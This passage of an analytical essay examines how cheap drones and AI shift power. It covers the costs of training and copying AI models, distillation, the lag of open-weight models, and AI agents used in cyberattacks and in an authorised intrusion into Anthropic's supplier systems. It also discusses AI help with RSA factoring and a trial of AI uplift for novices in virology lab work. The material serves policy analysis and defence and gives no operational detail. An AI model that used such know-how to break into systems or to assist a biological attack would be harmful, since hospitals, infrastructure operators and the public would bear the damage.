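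Davis thinks armies on land now face both problems. They need many troops together to capture a position, but drones find and kill large groups on the way there. So the troops have to approach in small groups, suppress the enemy's drones, gather quickly for the attack and then spread out again.

This is less of a break with Biddle than Davis suggests, since Biddle had long argued that armies survive modern firepower by spreading out and hiding. The two differ mainly over how far drones have pushed that process. Assault groups number two to four men, which suggests that drones have pushed it a long way. But James Patton Rogers of Cornell University points out that drones have given neither Ukraine nor Russia a victory, only a "brutal attritional stalemate".

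The sceptics also have a good case in the Gulf. Reed takes the Shahed very seriously but concludes that such drones strain defences and cannot by themselves make an enemy give up its aims. *The 'obscene economics' of modern warfare* (Ma, 2026) quotes Noah Ramos, an investment strategist who expects cheap weapons to work alongside expensive ones rather than replace them. Horowitz and Kahn compare precise mass to the machine gun and the tank, which every serious army eventually had to adopt. On present evidence, drones have affected how armies move and what they must defend much more than who wins.

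### Whose power rose

Middle-ranking states with factories have gained the most. Iran could not keep American and Israeli aircraft out of its sky, but it could still shut down a gas plant and kill soldiers hundreds of kilometres away. In July, Trump reportedly called off a major attack because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). Iran's ballistic missiles contributed more to this than its drones did. Iran still lost its supreme leader and much of its military, so it gained the ability to make a war more damaging for the United States but could not prevent one.

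Iran also used its drones against the Gulf states, smaller countries that had not taken part in the attack on it. Iran fired 83% of its drones and missiles at them and 17% at Israel, according to Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran's missiles and drones*. Drones reduced America's advantage over Iran but also made Iran more dangerous to its neighbours, much as Menelik's rifles had helped Ethiopia both resist Italy and conquer Kaffa.

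Armed groups have gained less. The Islamic State dropped grenades from small commercial drones at Mosul in 2016, and in January 2024 an Iraqi militia's drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. But Iran supplied the long-range drones that Hezbollah and the Iraqi militias used, and these groups might struggle to replace them if Iran stopped. They can buy quadcopters themselves, but a few hundred do not amount to precise mass.

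Large producers may gain most in the long run. Davis writes that Ukraine, with only the world's 57th-largest economy, can afford to make millions of drones a year. China could make far more. It already supplies engines and electronics for Russia's Gerans, and Ramos warns that several American missiles and bombs depend on Chinese parts. If drones from both sides largely cancel each other out, the country with more factories will have an advantage that a poorer one can't easily overcome.

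Small firms now play a larger part in the arms business. Brave1, a Ukrainian state agency founded in 2023, funds and tests weapons from hundreds of start-ups, and one Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 drones a month. Established firms have also received large orders because interceptors are in short supply. In July the US Army gave Lockheed Martin a production contract worth up to $58.6 billion, Army Times (2026) reported.

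Governments have used drones against rebels as well as foreign armies. In Sudan's civil war, Iran supplied them to government forces, and drone strikes on towns have killed many civilians. Rebels can buy small drones too, but a government usually has more money, foreign suppliers and safe places to launch from. It may also need fewer loyal soldiers if a few drone crews can do the work of a battalion.

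## How AI capabilities are copied and who stays ahead

A trained AI model is a computer file, so anyone who has it can make a thousand copies for almost nothing, whereas a country that wants another thousand drones has to build them. AI would be one of the most democratic technologies ever made if power depended only on how hard a weapon is to manufacture, as Orwell mostly assumed. But the first copy can be extremely expensive to make, and every user needs computer chips to run the model.

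### Training, copying and running a model

An AI model consists mainly of *parameters*, or weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set them by *training*, in which computers process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the parameters to reduce errors. This takes a great deal of *compute*, or computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cost of compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

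Copying an AI model costs far less than developing one. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about six hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection.

Running the model is harder, because its parameters must fit in the chips' own memory for it to answer quickly. Kimi K3 would need about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or 8 if its owner compressed each parameter to half a byte. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, says in *Our latest work* that such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $40,000 each, the chips for this one free model would cost $320,000–600,000. A small user can rent them instead, but a company serving millions of people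 needs whole data centres. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

So each copy of a model costs almost nothing, but the cost of adopting it depends on how many people will use it and how heavily.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues attribute the fall to computing power per dollar, which doubled roughly every two years, and to better methods, which halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Together these would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold a year that the ImageNet prices imply.

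Pilz and colleagues express this in three equations:

- *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*): an investment of *i* dollars buys *b* computing operations.
- *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*): those operations produce a model with performance *p*.
- *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)): performance therefore depends on the investment.

Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better methods raise *f*ₐ. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given sum of money buys higher performance each year. The same improvements cause both effects, so a small company cannot gain access without a large company also gaining performance.

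Suppose a new ability, such as writing working software, appears once performance passes some level. The largest investor reaches that level first. A medium-sized company follows when training has become cheaper, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the largest investor has moved on to abilities that nobody else has, so the parties stay in the same order even as capabilities spread.

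The leader's advantage may be greatest just after its model becomes good enough for a particular use. A model that cannot quite write coherent sentences is useless as a chatbot, but a slight improvement may attract millions of customers. For a time, only the leader can sell the better model.

### How long the smaller party waits

A simple example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose performance is the base-10 logarithm of efficiency times budget, so each extra point takes ten times as much effective compute. The leader spends $1 billion on each new model and the follower spends $10 million. Efficiency rises tenfold a year for both.

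| Year | Efficiency | Leader's performance | Follower's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 13 | 11 |

The follower reaches every level two years after the leader, and the gap stays at two points forever.

To find the wait in general, let *R* be the leader's budget divided by the follower's, and let *g* be the yearly gain in efficiency. The follower catches up with an old level once efficiency has grown enough to make up for its smaller budget. That happens after *T* years, where *g* to the power *T* equals *R*. So:

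*T* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

Here *T* = ln(100) / ln(10) = 2 years. A party with $1 million would wait three years, so having a tenth of the money adds one year. At the 3.6-fold yearly gain that Pilz and colleagues' figures imply, the $10 million party would wait about 3.6 years.

The formula holds whenever performance rises with efficiency times budget, whether or not the relationship is logarithmic. The logarithm affects only the size of the gap in points, and a point may be worth much more at one level than at another.

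In practice, the leading AI companies can increase their investment quickly. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums cover running models as well as training them.

If the leader's budget grows by a factor *h* each year while the follower's stays fixed, the wait for a level that the leader reaches in year *t* becomes:

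*T* = (ln(*R*) + *t* × ln(*h*)) / ln(*g*)

The table applies this to year 4 of the example.

| Budgets | Gap in year 4 | Wait for the level the leader reached in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fixed | 2 points | 2 years |
| Leader's triples each year, follower's fixed | 3.9 points | 3.9 years |
| Both triple each year | 2 points | 1.4 years |

The wait is shorter in the last row because the follower's growing budget helps it reach the leader's earlier levels sooner. But the follower is no closer to the leader's current level, because the leader's budget has grown just as fast.

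### Shortcuts to a leader's capabilities

The basic model assumes that each party trains its own AI and that both benefit equally from better methods. In practice, followers have caught up much faster than this implies. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high on Epoch's index of general ability, 148 against 150. If methods improved only as fast as they did for ImageNet, about 2.5-fold a year, reaching that score with one-eleventh of the compute should have taken more than two and a half years.

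Methods for language models may be improving faster than that, but they would have to improve more than a hundredfold a year to explain the whole difference. The Chinese developers may also have used better methods than OpenAI did, or learned from other companies' models.

The quickest way to use a leader's capabilities is to buy access to them. Most companies sell this access through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to a model on the company's computers. The customer doesn't have to wait years to use the model but doesn't get a copy of it, so the company can still raise the price, refuse requests or close the account.

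The developer of an *open-weight* model gives up that control by publishing the parameters, which anyone can then download, run and modify. The developer cannot later take them back, charge for them or enforce rules on their use. Armed groups that depend on Iran for long-range drones are in a weaker position than the model's users, because they run out of drones if Iran stops sending them. But the model's users get only what the developer has already achieved. They usually don't get the training data, and they need the developer's next release, or a great deal of money, to keep up.

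*Distillation* copies a model's behaviour without access to its parameters. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained a small model from Meta on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison, their model, Alpaca, won 90 times and OpenAI's won 89.

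That result made the copies look better than they were. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested such copies later that year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. People rated the copies highly because the copies had learned the original's confident style, but they were much less accurate on questions that the training examples did not cover. The weaker model still needed enough knowledge of its own, and acquiring it took compute.

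Distillation works better when the examples contain reasoning as well as answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, many of them worked solutions from its R1 model. One of the smaller models solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics test. The same small model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Companies can make this kind of copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions.

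When a developer publishes a more efficient way to train models, its followers can use it too. A follower that learns how to train a model with half the compute still has to pay for that half, but its method is no longer behind. If the leader keeps the method secret, halving the cost of training gives it the same advantage as doubling its budget. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that such knowledge now spreads mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

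Stealing a model's parameters gives the thief as much as an open-weight release would, but doesn't give them to everyone else. A rival company or foreign government that stole them would avoid the cost of training but would still need chips to run the model. Once the leader improved, the thief would have to steal again or learn to train its own models to keep up.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

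In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the access effect for people who use AI rather than train it. They found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five *benchmarks*, or standard tests, of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

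The price falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for something new, until competition pushes the price down. So these prices reflect profit margins as well as efficiency. A reader of the post pointed out that some companies may also be selling below cost with their investors' money. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a somewhat slower fall, between fivefold and tenfold a year.

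*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices. Providers charge by the *token*, a word or part of a word, and Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before they answer and so use more tokens.

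These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could pass a fixed test, while Zhu measured prices across the market. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions might have been in the models' training data changed the index's yearly fall by 0.49 log points, but hardly affected the ranking of the models.

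People can now get what the best model could do in early 2025 for almost nothing, but those who always want the best available model may be paying as much as before. Costs are different again for people who run their own copy of a model, because token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*).

Cheaper AI can come from the leading companies as well as from challengers. OpenAI made both o3-mini and the far cheaper model that matched it. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of capability.

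### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

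The lag has gone up and down without clearly shrinking. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January, up from three in October 2025.

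A lag in months can make the gap look smaller than it is. Edwards and Emberson also found that open models were 8 points behind on their index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress at that rate. The two measures can differ because closed models improve in jumps. When a much better closed model appears, the gap in points widens at once, but an open model that matched a four-month-old closed model is still only about four months behind.

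The lag also depends on the skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general, but it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government test of cyberattack skills, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Barry based his estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 4–7 months in the same field for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and 6–10 months for earlier models, so the gap in this field does seem to be narrowing.

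Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leaders by a year or less. An individual with a few thousand dollars had to wait perhaps three times as long as a company that could run the largest open models. That wait is still much shorter than the decades France needed to raise its own archers.

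### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If Anthropic had used a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro internally for three months before releasing one, the true lag would be about six months rather than three.

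Companies hold some models back. Epoch AI's list of models includes an AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, that Google DeepMind had not released. A developer might keep a model private because it needs more testing, seems too dangerous to sell, or is worth more inside the company.

If a company withholds a model, customers can't rent it, and rivals can't distil it because they can't send it questions. Thieves can still steal it, and employees can still take what they know to another company.

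But a company that withholds a model gives up sales that could pay for its next one, and its customers may go to a less cautious rival. Withholding also cannot stop the access effect. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if a leading developer decides a model is too dangerous to deploy, others will eventually be able to afford to train something similar. Withholding therefore works best as a way to gain time, and how much time depends on the rivals' budgets and methods.

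### AI that speeds up AI research

The leaders could also pull away if their models helped them discover better training methods. In the example above, suppose these models raise the yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to a hundredfold. If everyone benefits, the follower's wait drops from two years to one. If only the leader benefits, the gap grows by a point every year, and the follower reaches the leader's year 3 level five years after the leader does. So the effect on the lead depends on who can use the models and whether the discoveries stay secret.

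Epoch AI's tests suggest that the models on sale are not ready to replace researchers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet do the job. In November Epoch AI reported that even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index, fell short of the standard it expects from employees.

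A model can still speed up research by writing code and running experiments, even if people supply the ideas. The leading companies may also have better models than the ones Epoch AI tested. The tests are only indirect evidence about whether AI can invent training methods, because drafting an article is a different task. AI probably speeds up the leaders' work somewhat already, but it is much less certain that it will soon do the inventing as well.

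Followers can also buy or download AI assistants, so they will get some of the extra speed. The leaders will probably get more, because they can use their best models before anyone else and have more chips for running thousands of copies at once.

### Ceilings and good-enough models

A leader's advantage shrinks when there is no room left to improve. Suppose that no model in the example can exceed a performance of 12. The leader reaches this ceiling in year 3 and the follower in year 5, and after that they are equal. Pilz and colleagues give the real case of handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget can gain almost nothing more.

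The ceiling may also lie in the task rather than the technology. If an app only has to recognise twenty spoken commands, a model that also understands rare words makes it no more useful. A lack of training data could have a similar effect, because a larger budget doesn't help much if there is nothing new to train on. But if one company owned the best data, its lead could grow.

Many paying customers seem to need only a good-enough model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. For those tasks, a three-month lag may not matter, and a customer might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

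AI in general shows little sign of reaching a ceiling. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models have improved more than twice as fast on Epoch AI's index as models without that kind of reasoning. Cloutier and colleagues add that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Models that reach the top of an old test may appear equal even though a harder test would separate them.

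When people compete, the standard for "good enough" also rises as their rivals improve. A translator may be satisfied with a model that makes no mistakes in a contract, but a trader whose program is slightly slower than a rival's can lose the whole profit on a deal, however good the program would have seemed a year earlier.

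## What cheap AI gives attackers and defenders

People could copy hacking tools for almost nothing long before they could copy AI models. The most damaging example is EternalBlue, a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to break into Windows computers. It used a flaw that the NSA had kept secret from Microsoft for several years.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released an update, or patch, that repaired the flaw EternalBlue exploited. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other stolen NSA tools. From then on, hackers could use it without the NSA's expertise in finding such flaws.

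On 12 May hackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread between computers by itself. It encrypted people's files, and the hackers demanded $300–600 to unlock them. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, caused up to $4 billion in losses and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts that run England's hospitals and ambulances. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

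NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it used EternalBlue, among other methods, to spread inside each victim's network. It also demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not get their files back. NotPetya hit Ukrainian ministries, banks and electricity firms, then reached foreign companies that did business in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The American government blamed the Russian military, and a White House estimate put the damage at $10 billion.

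EternalBlue let North Korea, which is very poor, do billions of dollars of harm, although the hackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom. Russia used the same tool against a weaker neighbour. The stolen tool therefore narrowed the gap in power between North Korea and richer states, but widened the gap between Russia and its neighbour.

Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and 105 days when NotPetya did. Microsoft could copy the patch as easily as hackers could copy EternalBlue, but somebody still had to install it on each machine. Many organisations put this off because an update can break other software, and a hospital cannot easily switch off the computer that runs a scanner. Some still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing free updates. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones,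 so one neglected machine could expose a whole network.

### Two encryption records in September 2026

AI can make existing tools easier to adopt by doing some of the expert work needed to adapt them. Two records in breaking RSA encryption are an example. The owner of an RSA key publishes the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who works out the primes can read the owner's encrypted messages. Researchers measure the product's size in bits, or binary digits.

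The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, when a team used tens of thousands of computers over several months, according to Scientific American's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced that he had factored an 862-bit number. He said he had used pencil and paper, and according to the magazine he had probably not used AI. But *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) credits Cognition's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September Stephen Weis announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude.

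The agents adapted existing software to run on *GPUs*, the chips that also run AI models. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, describes this as faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 chips were running at once. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $525,000. Weis used idle chips, which most hackers, unlike a large AI company, do not have.

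A 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to break as the 896-bit one, according to the standard formula for the difficulty of factoring. Breaking it would take 900 GPU-years, or about five weeks on 10,000 chips. Some old systems still use keys of this size, and Weis warned that many organisations with large stocks of GPUs could now break them. The usual 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to break as the 896-bit one and would take about a trillion GPU-years.

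Longer keys therefore add far more work for the attacker than for the owner. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work about a billionfold, but the owner's only several times. A better mathematical method could undo this advantage. Anthropic announced a new result in cryptography in November, but Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*, quotes the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai as saying that it does not threaten today's encryption.

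### Break-ins by AI agents

Most hackers don't need to break encryption, because they can look for a badly protected program instead. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic allows outside researchers to test its defences. Chowdhary (2026) writes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

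Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of failing to disclose all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had looked at as little data as possible.

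Both companies have an interest in how people see the break-in, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, Cognition's head of security, read Cathedral's draft report and thought the problem was serious. He said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic told reporters that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. If so, the agents failed against what a rich company had defended best and got in through its suppliers.

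Criminals and governments are using such agents too. Switzerland has confirmed the first five attacks with AI agents on targets there, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* describes an attack on French targets by Russian-speaking hackers. Arghire's *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (2026) reports that the Commission took some services offline after an attack but found no evidence that the hackers had stolen data.

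Both strong and weak parties seem to be adopting AI for attacks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI hacking tool. Hackers had used it to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. These cases don't show how often AI attacks succeed, because failed attacks may go unnoticed.

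### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, describes how the company Alt Security examined software that connects AI assistants to other programs. After some human research, its AI tool helped find dozens of flaws, and one researcher said the work took three days. Developers had fixed the five flaws Alt Security had made public, but many it had reported privately were still unpatched.

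AI can also write patches. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws unknown to the organisers and wrote patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

So AI can repair many of the flaws it finds, at least in software whose code is open. Getting the repairs onto every computer is much harder. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, told Matthews that companies receive more warnings than they can deal with and depend on old systems that take a long time to replace. She expects companies to need three to five years to become resilient enough, though she said AI companies might predict 18 months.

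### When more investment helps the defender

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that the balance between attack and defence can reverse as both sides invest more. They gave the example of an invasion. If both armies are small, the defender cannot guard the whole border, and a few extra soldiers may help the attacker find a gap. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover every gap.

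Software can work the same way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that the attacker and the defender search separately and each find a share *p* of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has not, so on average it has:

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If the attacker and defender each independently find 10% of 100 flaws, and the defender repairs the ones it finds, the attacker has 9 it can use. If each finds 50%, the attacker has 25. At 90%, the number falls back to 9 because the defender has already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds.

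This assumes that everyone installs every patch. If a user installs only a share *i* of the patches, the attacker has 100 × *p* × (1 − *i* × *p*) usable flaws. The table gives this number for three kinds of user.

| Share of flaws each side finds | User installs every patch | User installs half | User installs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 90 |
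| 99% | 1 | 50 | 99 |

The number of usable flaws peaks when *p* equals 1/(2*i*). For a user who installs half the patches or fewer, that peak is at 100% or beyond, so better tools for finding flaws only make that user less safe. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues similarly, about organisations that lag in security, that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps a company only if it invests in defence.

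Even a careful user may not be safe, since one flaw can be enough for an attacker. If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 99% of them, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. Developers also keep adding new code with new flaws. But two sides that use the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first.

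Organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, such as hospitals, town councils and small manufacturers, are the most likely to be harmed. A large cloud company can search its own code for flaws with the best models and update its computers within days. Cheap AI could therefore give weak attackers, such as criminal gangs, more power over weak targets such as hospitals, but little over Google or Microsoft.

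The reversal may never come in some fields. Pilz and colleagues note that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely between technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. They suggest that biology might too, because even a very good protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found that biology already favours attackers and that AI may add to their advantage. A vaccine also takes much longer to test, make and distribute than a software patch.

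### Could AI help a novice make a virus?

Biology also differs from hacking in that an attacker has to do physical work. If people fail at this work mainly because they lack information, AI could remove the obstacle almost for free. It may help much less if what they lack is practice, just as written instructions could not turn a recruit into a longbowman.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, and were trained only in safety and in how to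 use AI.

The participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common type of laboratory virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. 69% of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and those with AI finished about six days sooner on average. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

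The trial was too small to rule out a large effect of AI on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it to succeed, but hardly anyone in either group did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that the task was hard for novices, but much weaker evidence that AI did not help.

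Much of the difficulty was probably a lack of hands-on practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle cells. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice could not easily spot the mistakes. Later models probably make fewer mistakes, so they could help more even if novices' lab skills are no better.

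Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial ended in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer tools specialise in biology, and a trained biologist could use any of these models better than a novice. However, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one.

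### Restricting dangerous capabilities or preparing for them

Governments could try to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, or accept that they will spread and prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued mainly for preparing. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed that governments track advanced chips, companies guard their models' weights, and developers build in safeguards against misuse.

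The case for restriction is that the world has enough terrorists for somebody to attempt an attack, and one success could kill millions. Toner accepts this but thinks restriction cannot last. Governments may be able to control the most advanced models, but the access effect keeps lowering the cost of any given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

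The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls were enormously costly even though the uranium bottleneck helped. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nobody can detect misuse of a model that runs on its user's own computer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting AI also blocks useful applications and becomes harder as more companies develop it.

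Toner instead proposes using *adaptation buffers*, her term for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in a leading model and when it spreads to almost everyone. During that time, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, and developers could use the best models to strengthen widely used software. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, developing vaccines that work against many viruses and storing protective equipment.

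Open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking skills by roughly half a year, but Hen expects companies to need three to five years to become resilient, so this buffer may be too short. If defenders needed four years and had a buffer of six months, they would be exposed for three and a half years. Holding back open releases for another year would cut that to two and a half. A buffer also doesn't protect against people who can already use the leading model, such as the Chinese hackers who used Anthropic's coding tool.

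Toner admits that her approach could fail if AI advances very quickly or if somebody finds a way to make released models much more dangerous. She also supports limited delays, since they lengthen the buffer. The disagreement is over whether restriction should be a permanent barrier or a way to gain time. For software, gaining time seems more realistic, but it helps only if somebody uses that time to replace old systems. Many hospitals did not install the patch against EternalBlue in the two months they had.

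Restrictions may last longer in biology if they cover materials as well as AI models. An attacker can download a model, but still has to obtain DNA, cells and equipment. Companies that sell DNA can check what customers order and who they are, whichever AI model the customers used. This works only if nearly all sellers take part, because an attacker can buy from any seller that doesn't check.

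## Cheap AI in competition between workers, firms and states

Most people use AI for ordinary work, and so do their competitors. Cheap AI therefore narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers only if the weaker ones gain more from it. The same applies to small companies and poor countries.

### Customer support agents

The best-known study of AI at work is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. During each customer chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, change or ignore.

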